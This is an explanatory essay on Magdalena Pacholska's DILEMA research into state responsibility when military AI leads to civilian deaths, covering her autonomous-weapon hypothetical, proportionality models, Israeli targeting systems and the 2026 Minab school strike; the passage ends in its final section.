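# Magdalena Pacholska's work in the DILEMA project on military AI

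## The DILEMA project and Pacholska's place in it

DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence) was a research project on the law, ethics and engineering of military AI. The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, hosted it, and Berenice Boutin, an international lawyer there, led it. The Asser Institute's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)* gives its dates as 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024. Magdalena Pacholska, an international lawyer who had earlier advised the Polish armed forces, joined in September 2021 with her own three-year fellowship. She studied who is responsible under international law when an army uses AI and the wrong people die. She argues that existing law already places responsibility on the commander and the state, and that the real gap is the law's unclear treatment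 of honest mistakes.

### What the project set out to do

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded DILEMA, awarding Boutin €615,000 under a programme on responsible innovation. Asser Institute's *Asser researcher wins NWO grant to research AI in the military context* gives the original title as "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies". The title later changed, but the main concern was still agency, which roughly means a person's capacity to judge and decide instead of going along with whatever a machine proposes. The published plan, Asser Institute's *Research Project*, gives the central question as how to ensure that military AI would "support but never replace critical judgement and decision-making by human soldiers".

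The plan divided this into three questions and gave each to a different discipline. A philosopher would ask why humans must stay involved in certain military functions, and would test an assumption behind the whole proposal, that without human agency nobody can comply with the law or answer for breaking it. A legal researcher would ask where human involvement matters most, examining each kind of military activity and type of AI, both when a state buys the technology and when it uses it. A computer scientist would ask how engineers can secure that involvement, develop ways to build legal norms into systems and to test and certify the result, and check how far a system optimised for the law can also be safe and effective.

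Much of the concern was about software that only advises. The plan raised the possibility that such tools in practice replace the human decision. An officer with no time to check the recommendations may simply approve them all. This is a harder problem than a robot that fires by itself, because the officer is still formally the one deciding.

The Asser Institute's *Project Team* lists eight members, five of them in law: Boutin, Pacholska, the military law professor Marten Zwanenburg, and the doctoral researchers Taylor Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska. Sadjad Soltanzadeh covered ethics and the philosophy of technology, Tomasz Żurek computer science, and Tom van Engers the modelling of legal knowledge. According to the Asser Institute's launch notice, the project's partners included the Dutch Ministry of Defence, NATO's legal office, the defence manufacturer Thales Nederland and the peace organisation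 PAX. The plan also included twice-yearly expert meetings in The Hague to agree on which public values should guide military AI, a goal relevant to the policy statement the team issued in 2023.

### Pacholska's fellowship

Pacholska joined the DILEMA project with separate funding and a narrower research question. The Asser Institute's *Dr Magdalena Pacholska joins the DILEMA Team as Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellow* (2021) dates her arrival to 1 September 2021. Her fellowship, an EU grant for individual researchers, paid for a project called "Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice", or I2 RAMP. *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, in the EU's research database CORDIS, records an EU contribution of €263,358.72, which covered the project's whole cost.

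I2 RAMP examined who can bear international responsibility when military AI leads to violations (individuals, states or both) and how that responsibility can be put into effect. A preliminary question was whether military AI differs enough from other advanced weapons to need separate treatment. The application also pointed to a gap in European policy, since the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, then the core EU document on the subject, expressly excluded military uses.

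Pacholska had advised the General Command of Poland's armed forces for two years on the legal side of operations in which several forces fight together. According to its description in CORDIS, her project was designed to combine this experience with DILEMA's expertise in ethics and computer science, and to produce results of operational as well as academic use. Military experience is useful here because much of the law of targeting depends on what a commander could practically have checked in the time available, which someone who has never worked in a headquarters can easily misjudge.

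Her conclusions do not fit the DILEMA plan perfectly, because the project was concerned with whether people exercise judgement as well as whether they are responsible. According to the closing report on CORDIS, the law already assigns the crucial targeting decisions, and responsibility for them, to commanders and their states, whether or not their systems use AI. This should reassure people worried about accountability, but it does less for those worried about agency, because a commander can be legally answerable for a decision that a machine effectively made. The duty to verify targets (explained below) partly addresses this problem, since a commander who approves recommendations without reading them may well breach that duty.

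Pacholska's fellowship ended on 31 August 2024. By 15 January 2025, when *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) appeared online, she was affiliated with the University of Haifa's Minerva Center, which studies the rule of law under extreme conditions. The article still belongs partly to the project, because the closing report had already listed it as a forthcoming output. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) is the main piece from the fellowship itself. A handbook chapter, *Autonomous weapons* (2023), covers similar ground for a wider readership. The table draws on the closing report, her institute profile and the project's own list, Asser Institute's *Publications*.

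| Phase | Date | Title | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 2022 | *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis* (working paper) | Żurek, Woodcock, van Engers | Modelling a legal judgement for decision-support software |
| Fellowship | December 2022 | *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* | None | State responsibility for mistaken attacks on civilians |
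| Fellowship | January 2023 | *DILEMA Statement* | Boutin, Klonowska, Soltanzadeh, Woodcock, Żurek | Global governance of military AI |
| Fellowship | 2023 | *"Neither Criminal Nor Civil"* | None | Russian state responsibility for the conduct of hostilities in Ukraine |
| Fellowship | December 2023 | *Autonomous weapons* | None | Overview of the technology and the legal debate |
| Fellowship | Preprint 2023, book 2024 | *Many Hands in the Black Box* | None | Responsibility of bodies such as NATO for AI they use |
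| Fellowship | 2024 | *Beyond the Headlines* (blog post) | Mimran, Dahan, Trabucco | AI-based systems in combat use by the Israeli military |
| Fellowship | 2024 | *Beyond Retribution* | van de Put | Reparations to individual victims of violations |
| Afterwards | January 2025 | *The use of facial recognition for targeting* | Rosenzweig | Identifying human targets by their faces |

Two of these, on Ukraine and on reparations, are about responsibility in war generally. This fits Pacholska's approach to military AI, which she treats as one case among others of a state breaking the law of war.

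### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflicts are fought and whom fighters must spare. It binds both sides, regardless of who started the war. Pacholska's arguments depend on a few of its rules.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at a farmer ploughing the next field. If the farmer starts laying mines for the gunner's convoy, he loses his protection while he does so. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misunderstand what the principle demands when they make the common claim that autonomous weapons violate it because machines cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Asser Institute's *New book chapter autonomous weapons* (2023) reports Pacholska's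 related view that asking whether a weapon itself can comply with IHL, instead of asking about the forces that deploy it, risks blurring the existing rules. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a farmer either, and the duty to distinguish between them falls on whoever fires it.

Precautions are the steps an attacker has to take before an attack. The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. As Queguiner sets out, it requires constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" the target. Suppose an informant reports that a building is an enemy headquarters. If a drone is overhead and there is time, the staff have to look, and if they see children filing in with schoolbags, they have to call off the strike. The rule requires only the checks that circumstances allow,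 so an attacker can make all of them and still be wrong.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but destroying the block with fifty families inside to kill him would be excessive. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which is one reason it is difficult to write software that assesses proportionality.

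A weapons review comes much earlier. Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would break the law. An army that wants a drone that recognises vehicles by their heat should find out before deploying it whether it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. Pacholska left this stage aside in the 2022 article but took it up in her chapter on international organisations. She argued there that surveillance drones should go through a legal review that includes privacy, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication many hands in the black box* (2023).

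### A state's responsibility and a person's guilt

After a breach, international law can pursue two different parties. One is the state, which is responsible when the law attributes the conduct to it and the conduct breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, codified these rules in 2001. Attribution does not require proof that anyone in the central government knew what was going on. An army commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's order counts as the state's act, even if it went beyond the commander's authority. As Pacholska puts it, what the commander was thinking is in principle irrelevant, though a particular rule of international humanitarian law (IHL) may still contain some element of intent. Much of her 2022 argument depends on whether the rule of distinction contains one.

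Criminal guilt attaches to a person and usually requires a guilty mind. If a battery commander shells a clinic because he trusted an old map and ignored fresh drone footage, his state has failed in its duty of precaution and is responsible for that failure. Convicting him of intentionally directing an attack against civilians is much harder, because carelessness is not the same as wanting to hit a clinic. The two regimes apply in parallel, and the state remains responsible even if the commander is not convicted.

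### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the alleged gap

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the United States define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that, after a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Pacholska thinks that lawyers often misread the word "selects". In military usage it means analysing possible targets for attack. Existing systems do this by comparing sensor data (heat, radar emissions, shape, trajectory) with a library of patterns that humans have defined. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, guns that protect ships, work this way. They detect an incoming missile, calculate the best moment to fire, and shoot it down faster than a crew could react.

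She reserves the term "fully autonomous weapon system" (FAWS) for a hypothetical weapon that learns and can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. In 2022 she wrote that no such weapon existed and that many military experts regarded it as fantasy. One finding of I2 RAMP was that no technical or agreed definition separates automated from autonomous systems, and that the choice of label depends on context and on who applies it.

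A decision-support system leaves the last step to a person. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists proposing targets and calculating an attack's expected collateral damage as typical functions. The system might flag a house as a probable command post, and an officer then accepts or rejects the suggestion. The recognition software could be identical to that in an autonomous weapon, but here a person decides whether to act on its output. How much the person's involvement matters depends on what they actually do. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the common assumption that these tools are benign because they merely assist. Marta Bo was an associate researcher in DILEMA, and this doubt is very close to the one the project started from.

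The alleged responsibility gap is the situation in which nobody can be held responsible for harm that an autonomous system has done. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about such a gap in 2004, with learning machines in mind. In the military version, roughly, an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it is a machine. The programmers did not foresee this particular behaviour, and the commander activated a system that had passed its tests and did not intend to hit civilians. Everyone involved therefore has a defence, and nobody can be held responsible for the deaths.

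This argument is strong when applied to criminal guilt, because intent is what is missing, but much weaker when applied to states. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, is one of the best-known statements of the problem. Pacholska points out in a footnote that even this report conceded that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state using the weapon. Human Rights Watch remains concerned, and its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that June, sets out what states should do to protect civilians from the threats of military AI. But the 2015 concession was a single remark, and most scholars treated state responsibility just as briefly. Two lawyers at DILEMA thought it deserved a proper analysis. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications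 of artificial intelligence*, called state responsibility a relatively underexplored perspective, and Pacholska built her 2022 article around it.

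## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake

Pacholska's 2022 article analyses one hypothetical incident. State Alpha is fighting an armed group, Beta, on foreign soil. Another state controls Beta, so the rules for international armed conflicts apply. An automated defence system guards Alpha's base near the front. It works like the guns that protect ships from missiles, but it also detects people. It flags anyone who enters a set perimeter with a weapon and shows signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads, unless they are wearing an allied uniform.

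One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. The villagers flee across the fields in the dark, carrying machetes in case Beta's fighters catch them. The system flags them as a possible target. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

The scenario then has two variants. In Variant I, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In Variant II, a fully autonomous version of the system fires without human approval. In both, the villagers are the target of the attack rather than bystanders near a lawful one, so the first question is whether Alpha has broken the rule of distinction.

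### Variant I: the commander authorises fire

In Variant I, Pacholska argues, Alpha may have broken no rule. She assumes that the commander could not feasibly have checked anything more. The killing is then what lawyers call an honest and reasonable mistake, in which the attacker takes every feasible precaution and sincerely believes the target is military, but is wrong.

Lawyers have written little about this situation, probably because real cases seldom raise it. In cases such as a missile crew shooting down an airliner, or the 2015 American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, the legal argument is usually about checks that somebody failed to make. That failure is itself a breach, so nobody has to decide whether the attack would have been unlawful without it. Variant I involves a mistake but no failed check.

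The answer then depends on whether distinction contains a mental element. Pacholska thinks it does, and her best authority is a 2005 award by the commission that heard claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Ethiopia had brought a claim over civilian property destroyed by Eritrean shelling. The commission accepted that the damage had occurred but saw no evidence of "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". She gives the award weight because tribunals very rarely have a mandate to decide whether a state, rather than a person, has broken IHL.

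The award supports her less firmly than she suggests. The commission said the shelling could also have been unlawful if it was indiscriminate, so it did not treat intent as the only test. Shells that wreck houses may have missed a lawful target, whereas Alpha's gun hit exactly the people it was aimed at. As she notes, the commission considered only serious violations, so its silence about lesser, unintended ones proves little.

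Her second authority is a 2017 High Court ruling in London on British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which described distinction as a rule that "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians". She concedes that this was arguably an aside, since the parties were disputing what counts as a "serious" violation. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision in June 2019, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Sale of arms to Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports. It faulted how the government had made its licensing decisions, so the description of distinction may survive, but it is weak support.

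She also cites three states. Israel has called a commander's intent critical in reviewing compliance with the principle of distinction. New Zealand's military manual says that an attack is not unlawful because a place honestly believed to be a military target later turns out to be civilian, and the American manual calls for a good-faith judgement based on the information available. Only the Israeli text mentions intent. The other two concern what the commander knew, and one can accept them without reading an intent requirement into the rule. Still, all three would probably excuse the commander in Variant I, and she finds no state that has clearly taken the opposite view.

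Older principles also support Pacholska's reading. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unnecessary destruction because it judged his decision by the facts as they had appeared to him. She acknowledges that this principle, which comes from a criminal case, may not apply to states. Another principle is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. She thinks the two together make her reading "defensible", and they support little more than that.

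If she is right, no state broke the law when the villagers were killed, and no state is responsible for their deaths. This is a real responsibility gap, but AI did not create it. The result would be the same if the sentries had spotted the group without an automated system. In her view, the legal outcome depends on whether the commander met the duty to verify the target, not on whether the false information came from a machine or a person.

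### The case for an objective rule

Other scholars think distinction has no mental element. Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne argued this in 2018 in a commentary on the British arms litigation. Additional Protocol I's list of grave breaches, the most serious violations, expressly requires that the attacker acted wilfully, but its basic rule says only that civilians shall not be the object of attack. The drafters evidently knew how to require intent, so its absence from the basic rule should matter. On this view, Alpha has broken the law in Variant I and owes reparation, even though the commander has committed no crime.

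This approach has two advantages. It gives the villagers' families a legal claim without treating a careful officer as a criminal, and it fits the general rules of state responsibility, which normally don't depend on what officials were thinking.

Marko Milanovic, who has written some of the fullest analysis of mistakes of fact, agrees with Pacholska. He and Sangeeta Shah argued before the European Court of Human Rights in 2021 that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake could negate. I don't find the word decisive, because one might reply that the commander in Variant I did mean to fire at these particular people.

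 What the commander lacked was the knowledge that they were civilians, and the treaty does not say whether that matters.

Milanovic's argument from the structure of the rules, which Hathaway and Khan set out in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), is stronger. He separates honest mistakes that are reasonable from those that are not. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew, working from an outdated map, took it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The crew's belief was honest, but somebody could easily have checked the map, so the attack broke the rules on precautions. No rule deals expressly with an attacker who has checked everything, but Milanovic infers from the rules as a whole that such an attacker has not broken the law. This seems right as far as it goes, because the treaty requires only feasible checks, and that limit would matter much less if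 a state were in breach every time the facts turned out differently.

Pacholska does reject one of his supporting points. States often compensate the victims of such mistakes without admitting liability, and he takes this as a sign that they see no violation. She answers that the United States made the same kind of payment after the attack on the Kunduz hospital, which many people regard as an obvious violation. Compensation without an admission of liability therefore doesn't show whether an attack was lawful.

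The best support for her conclusion came after she wrote, in the case about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Mistake of fact was one of the issues, and Milanovic and Shah (2023), in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief*, gave it a separate part of their submission. On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths of everyone on board, 298 people according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, reports that the court called mistakes very common in armed conflict and treated as decisive whether the attacker had taken "all feasible precautions". This implies that an attacker who had taken them all would have a good defence. But the court was applying the right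 to life in the light of IHL, so it did not settle whether distinction itself has a mental element.

In practice, a lot depends on how often a mistake is reasonable. Hathaway and Khan draw on more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties and find that many errors were predictable results of a system in which the military learned little from earlier ones. They argue that the law should stress a state's duty to correct such a system. If Alpha's guns had already fired on fleeing villagers twice that year, the commander on the third night might still have acted reasonably on what he knew, even though Alpha as a whole had not.

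In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) responds to Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that unpunished mistakes by autonomous weapons are no worse than the unpunished mistakes soldiers already make. She argues that human and machine errors feed into each other, and that an existing accountability gap is no reason to accept a new one. Her argument is about criminal responsibility, but it also bears on the claim that AI makes no difference in Variant I. The sentries there look into a dark field after a machine has warned them that the people in it may be hostile. The legal answer depends on a question of fact, namely whether the sentries check the alarm independently or just agree with it.

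### Variant II: the weapon fires alone

Pacholska finds Variant II easier. Nobody asked the sentries, so Alpha did not do everything feasible to verify the target, which breached the rules on both precautions and distinction. The remaining question is whether the breach can be attributed to Alpha, given that a machine fired.

Because international humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, Pacholska focuses on the commander's earlier decision to use a weapon that could attack without verification, rather than on the moment of firing. That decision was the wrongful conduct, and it is attributed to Alpha because the commander is a state organ under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. In her view, this is enough to hold Alpha responsible, without proof of guilt or of a causal link between the decision and the deaths.

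Pacholska says that Alpha breached the rule of distinction in Variant II, even though nobody meant to attack civilians. This fits with Variant I only if the mental element works as a kind of excuse, available to an attacker whose belief was honest and reasonable. A commander who never looked at the people in the field had no such belief about them. She does not spell out this reasoning.

Boutin also concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility, but she examines the human conduct more closely. She argues that attribution requires human conduct that caused or contributed to the breach. The conduct of an operator who formally supervises a system but has no real chance to influence it may not be enough. For weapons that run by themselves once activated, she bases attribution on the conduct of the people who decided to deploy them and set their limits. For systems that recommend targets,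 she would look to the operator or to those who adopted the system, depending on who had actual control.

The two routes have the same result for the villagers' families, because Alpha has to make reparation either way. But they may differ in what Alpha has to change. A responsible state must also stop the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, offer guarantees that it will not happen again. Better training might be enough if one commander was at fault, but if the fault lies with the ministry that bought the gun and approved its settings, the ministry has to change those settings.

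More recent writing has not replied directly to either of them. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), Zigane agrees that attribution is simple when a state's own forces use AI. Attribution is harder when an armed group uses it, because courts disagree about how much control a state must have over the group. If Beta had fielded the gun, its sponsor's responsibility would depend on how much control was required. But Zigane moves quickly from harm to civilians to a breach of IHL, and Variant I shows why that step needs an argument.

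### Weapons as agents of the state

Pacholska worries that if Alpha is responsible only because the commander did wrong, the commander may face disciplinary or even criminal charges. She imagines an officer using a very complex weapon that has passed its legal review, in conditions like those of the tests. The weapon malfunctions anyway. She thinks it would be unfair to put that officer through the military justice system.

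Pacholska would attribute the weapon's conduct directly to the state. International law has no general rule making states responsible for their objects, only special regimes for things such as spacecraft. However, the official commentaries to the 2001 articles often refer to a state's "organs or agents". The International Court of Justice defined "agent" in its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion as, in short, "any person through whom" an organisation acts. She proposes reading Article 4 to cover agents as well as organs, and counting a fully autonomous weapon as an agent.

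She says this is a proposal for future law that nobody has used in practice. In the article she writes only that it "might be fairer", while the Asser Institute (2022) wrote in its summary that such weapons "ought to be" treated this way. The legal basis is weak. The definition refers to a person, and according to the commentaries an act of the state must involve a human being or group. The 1949 opinion was also about harm done to the UN's agents, not by them, although the International Law Commission later adopted the definition in its rules on the responsibility of international organisations.

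The law of state responsibility can hold Alpha responsible without anyone punishing the officer, so the charge of unfairness does not quite apply to it. Her example raises a more awkward problem, because an officer who trusts a reviewed and tested weapon, in the conditions it was tested for, has arguably made an honest and reasonable mistake. If so, he breached nothing, and Alpha is not responsible through him either. Under the agent proposal, the officer would still be spared, but there would also be conduct for which Alpha could be responsible.

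But that conduct must still break a rule, which raises a difficulty for the proposal that she does not discuss. If distinction has a mental element, it is unclear whose mind counts when the agent is a machine. The weapon has no belief about the villagers that could be honest or reasonable. If the commander's belief counts instead, the proposal adds very little, because Alpha is already responsible if the commander was careless and would be excused if the commander was careful.

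The law could drop the mental element for machines and hold Alpha responsible whenever its weapon attacks civilians. Pacholska points to a possible model in national laws that make owners strictly liable for damage caused by their animals. Alpha would then be liable when its gun mistakes villagers for fighters, but not when its human sentries make the same mistake. This is arguably justified, since a state that hands a decision to a machine can fairly be asked to bear the risk. But a special rule for AI would be in tension with the article's main claim that AI raises no special problem for state responsibility.

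The precautions rule offers a more limited solution, because it depends on which checks were feasible rather than on what anyone believed. In Variant II, the gun could have consulted the sentries but did not, which is enough for a breach if its conduct counts as Alpha's. The rule would not help with a weapon that made every available check and was still wrong, a case that matches Variant I except that the machine takes the commander's place.

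A state may also avoid responsibility by invoking force majeure, an event beyond its control that excuses otherwise wrongful conduct. Pacholska writes in a footnote to the article that a simple mechanical malfunction usually qualifies. An example would be a jammed mechanism that sends a shell into a village. She distinguishes this from a design failure that the state overlooked, which could lead to responsibility under the duty to review new weapons. A recognition system that takes a machete for a sign of attack has done what its design and training led it to do, so its error differs from a mechanical breakdown. Article 23 of the 2001 articles also denies the excuse to a state that helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Pacholska warns against treating every AI failure as a technical error, and cites UN investigators' concern about how often the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen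 used that explanation.

Boutin is more critical of a similar proposal based on Article 8, which covers those who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. She calls it problematic because it treats AI as an independent agent and so supports the idea that machines could have legal personality or moral agency. Pacholska anticipates this objection and says her agents would have neither. Her proposal is still in tension with her 2023 chapter *Autonomous weapons*, which warns against anthropomorphising these systems. The two do not contradict each other outright, because the chapter, according to the Asser Institute's summary, defends existing law as "more than sufficient" for existing weapons, while the agent proposal concerns weapons that do not yet exist.

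### Responsibility before the weapon is used

Boutin emphasizes what a state must do before it deploys a weapon, which Pacholska's article leaves aside. A state can be responsible for developing or buying a system in breach of its obligations, even if the system never hurts anyone. Besides the Article 36 weapons review, states have a duty under the Geneva Conventions to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, which in Boutin's view means designing and training AI to comply. If tests show that a system cannot comply with a rule, the state must stop the project or give people a larger role in the decision. A state that buys from a company must make its own enquiries, and secrecy or technical complexity does not excuse it from doing so.

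In Variant I, Alpha's system looks for people who carry weapons, avoid roads and ignore warnings. Villagers running from an attack at night may well do all three. A reviewer could have foreseen this before anyone switched the system on, particularly at a base close to inhabited villages. The commander may have done everything possible in the few minutes available, but the people who chose the criteria had much longer. Alpha could therefore be responsible for how it prepared the weapon, even if the attack itself was lawful.

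That is not certain, because Article 36 does not demand a weapon that never errs. Boutin asks whether a diligence standard is enough for technology this unpredictable, and suggests that states debate strict liability. But her approach identifies a possible breach that the story of Variant I leaves out, without treating the weapon as an agent. It is the more promising way to narrow the gap because it puts the duty on the people who still have time to prevent the mistake.

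International organisations buy AI too, not just states. Their use of it has grown over the past decade with little discussion of the legal consequences, according to the Asser Institute. Pacholska's chapter *Many Hands in the Black Box* examines how they buy and deploy AI surveillance technology, with NATO as one of its cases.

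## AI in the choice of targets: proportionality, the Gospel and facial recognition

The gun in Pacholska's 2022 article fires at people or warns a commander about them, but much of the military AI in use today sorts intelligence at headquarters and recommends what to attack. Pacholska wrote about such software with three different groups of co-authors. The legal question is still whether somebody checked the target properly, but that is harder to answer when the check consists of a person approving a machine's proposal.

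### Putting numbers on proportionality

The earliest of these pieces, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Żurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers, 2022), came from inside the DILEMA team. It presents a weighting model for decision-support software, which compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the expected military advantage. It also discusses legal and ethical problems with using the model, including whether its results can be explained and how it fits the "reasonable commander" standard, which is based on what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information.

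Two of the four later built a related model with the lawyer Jonathan Kwik. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a system that lists the available attacks, predicts the possible results of each, and scores those results for military advantage and civilian welfare. It multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products. For example, a hypothetical strike with an 80% chance of killing no civilians and a 20% chance of killing five has an expected toll of one death. The system then rejects any attack whose expected harm is too high for its expected advantage. A coefficient called *p* sets the limit.

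The arithmetic is easy once the scores exist, but Zurek and colleagues consider producing them the main difficulty. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is much less clear whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, or whether either is acceptable if the enemy's high command is meeting there. A commander could supply the scores, or the system could learn them from examples that people have labelled. The researchers leave open whether learning the scores this way counts as human control, but they hold the commander legally responsible in both cases.

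A model with a fixed coefficient *p* gives one answer about a strike, even where two reasonable commanders may lawfully disagree. Whoever sets *p* therefore makes part of the judgement in advance, without seeing the target. Software that only estimates how many people a strike would kill is easier to defend, because the commander still has to decide whether that number is too high.

### The Gospel and Lavender

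In February 2024, four months into the war in Gaza, Pacholska turned to AI systems that the Israeli military was already using in combat. She wrote *Beyond the Headlines* with Tal Mimran, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. Some media had accused the Israeli military of running a "mass assassination factory" with AI. The four thought that this coverage misunderstood both how armies work and what the software can do.

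Mimran and colleagues describe two targeting tools. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, helps intelligence staff find possible targets and improve their recommendations. Fire Factory does more of the planning, using large datasets, including records of targets that commanders approved in the past, to calculate how much ammunition is needed, propose timings, and rank and allocate targets. They also report that an AI tool produced 200 target options in seconds during the war, a task that would have taken analysts weeks. They attribute these options to a system that Israel's signals intelligence unit had used in 2021 to find Hamas missile commanders, but they don't make clear whether this system is the Gospel.

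In their view the Gospel is neither a weapon nor a decision-making system, because commanders may disregard its recommendations. Of the Israeli systems they discuss, only the missile defences Iron Dome and David's Sling count as autonomous weapons. The Gospel therefore falls outside the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a gap that has since led to calls for separate rules on decision support. But they classify it as a "means of warfare", a broader category that covers equipment used to facilitate military operations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new means as well as new weapons. Israel has not joined the Protocol, and they doubt that Article 36 binds states outside it. They still think Israel ought to review such tools, and that the review should in principle cover human rights law too. The case for reviewing these tools is one of the most useful points in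 the post, since an army could otherwise avoid scrutiny by calling a system mere software.

Mimran and colleagues are more worried about how people use the tool. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An analyst who has seen forty good recommendations in a row will probably check the forty-first less carefully. They accept that this is difficult to avoid in heavy fighting, and they want armies to address it in training. They also worry that nobody may be able to explain why the software picked out a particular person, which would make it harder to investigate a strike. But they object to "glorifying human attributes" to make machines look bad, and they point out that accountability for battlefield mistakes is virtually nonexistent with or without AI.

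Two months later, the outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on another Israeli system, Lavender, and their account makes training look like a weak remedy. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, analyses the reports in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. Lavender reportedly gave each Palestinian a score from 1 to 100 for the probability of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on signs such as communication patterns and past use of certain devices. In the first six weeks of the war it recommended at least 37,000 people as targets, with a reported error rate of 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people had no such affiliation.

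One source described spending 20 seconds on each target and checking dozens a day. For some junior militants, officers reportedly checked only that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The claims come from unnamed insiders, and the Israeli military disputes them. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack.

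Andersin argues that such a superficial check cannot satisfy the principle of distinction. She also explains that a confidence score can mislead, because an officer who sees a score of 92 beside a name starts from that number and needs a strong reason to move away from it. This kind of check could not catch some errors, because the military had reportedly widened its definition of a Hamas operative and the lists came to include police and civil defence workers. An officer could confirm that the software had applied the definition correctly and still approve an attack on a civilian.

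Pacholska's legal framework covers the 20-second check fairly well. A commander who approves names almost unread has not done everything feasible to verify them, so the state is responsible, whatever the software did. It is harder to say what "feasible" means at this pace. If the software produces hundreds of names a day and ten officers are on duty, they may be unable to spend longer on each name, but the army could have assigned more people or attacked fewer targets. If lawyers judge feasibility only by what the officers on duty could do, an army can reduce its legal duty by working faster.

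Mimran and colleagues mention that the speed and volume of decisions strain human capacity, but do not take the point this far. Andersin suggests slowing the process and limiting the use of these tools where civilians are present. This addresses the problem more directly than training, because training does not give an officer with 20 seconds any more time.

### The school in Minab

In 2022 Pacholska asked whether an attack based on faulty intelligence from an AI system involves a mistake of fact or a technical error. A technical error may count as force majeure, while a mistake of fact has to be honest and reasonable. A real case arose on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab.

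Amnesty International counts 156 people killed, including more than 120 children, while Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports. A preliminary Pentagon investigation indicated that American forces had carried out the strike, according to The Washington Post (2026). The administration had still not directly accepted blame by July, the Associated Press (2026) found.

The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Amnesty International, guided weapons directly hit the school, along with 12 buildings in the compound, so this was probably not a stray missile. Sources told reporters that the military had mistaken the site for a Guards naval base, at least partly because its intelligence was out of date.

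American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an AI-powered program for combining data and supporting decisions. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help.

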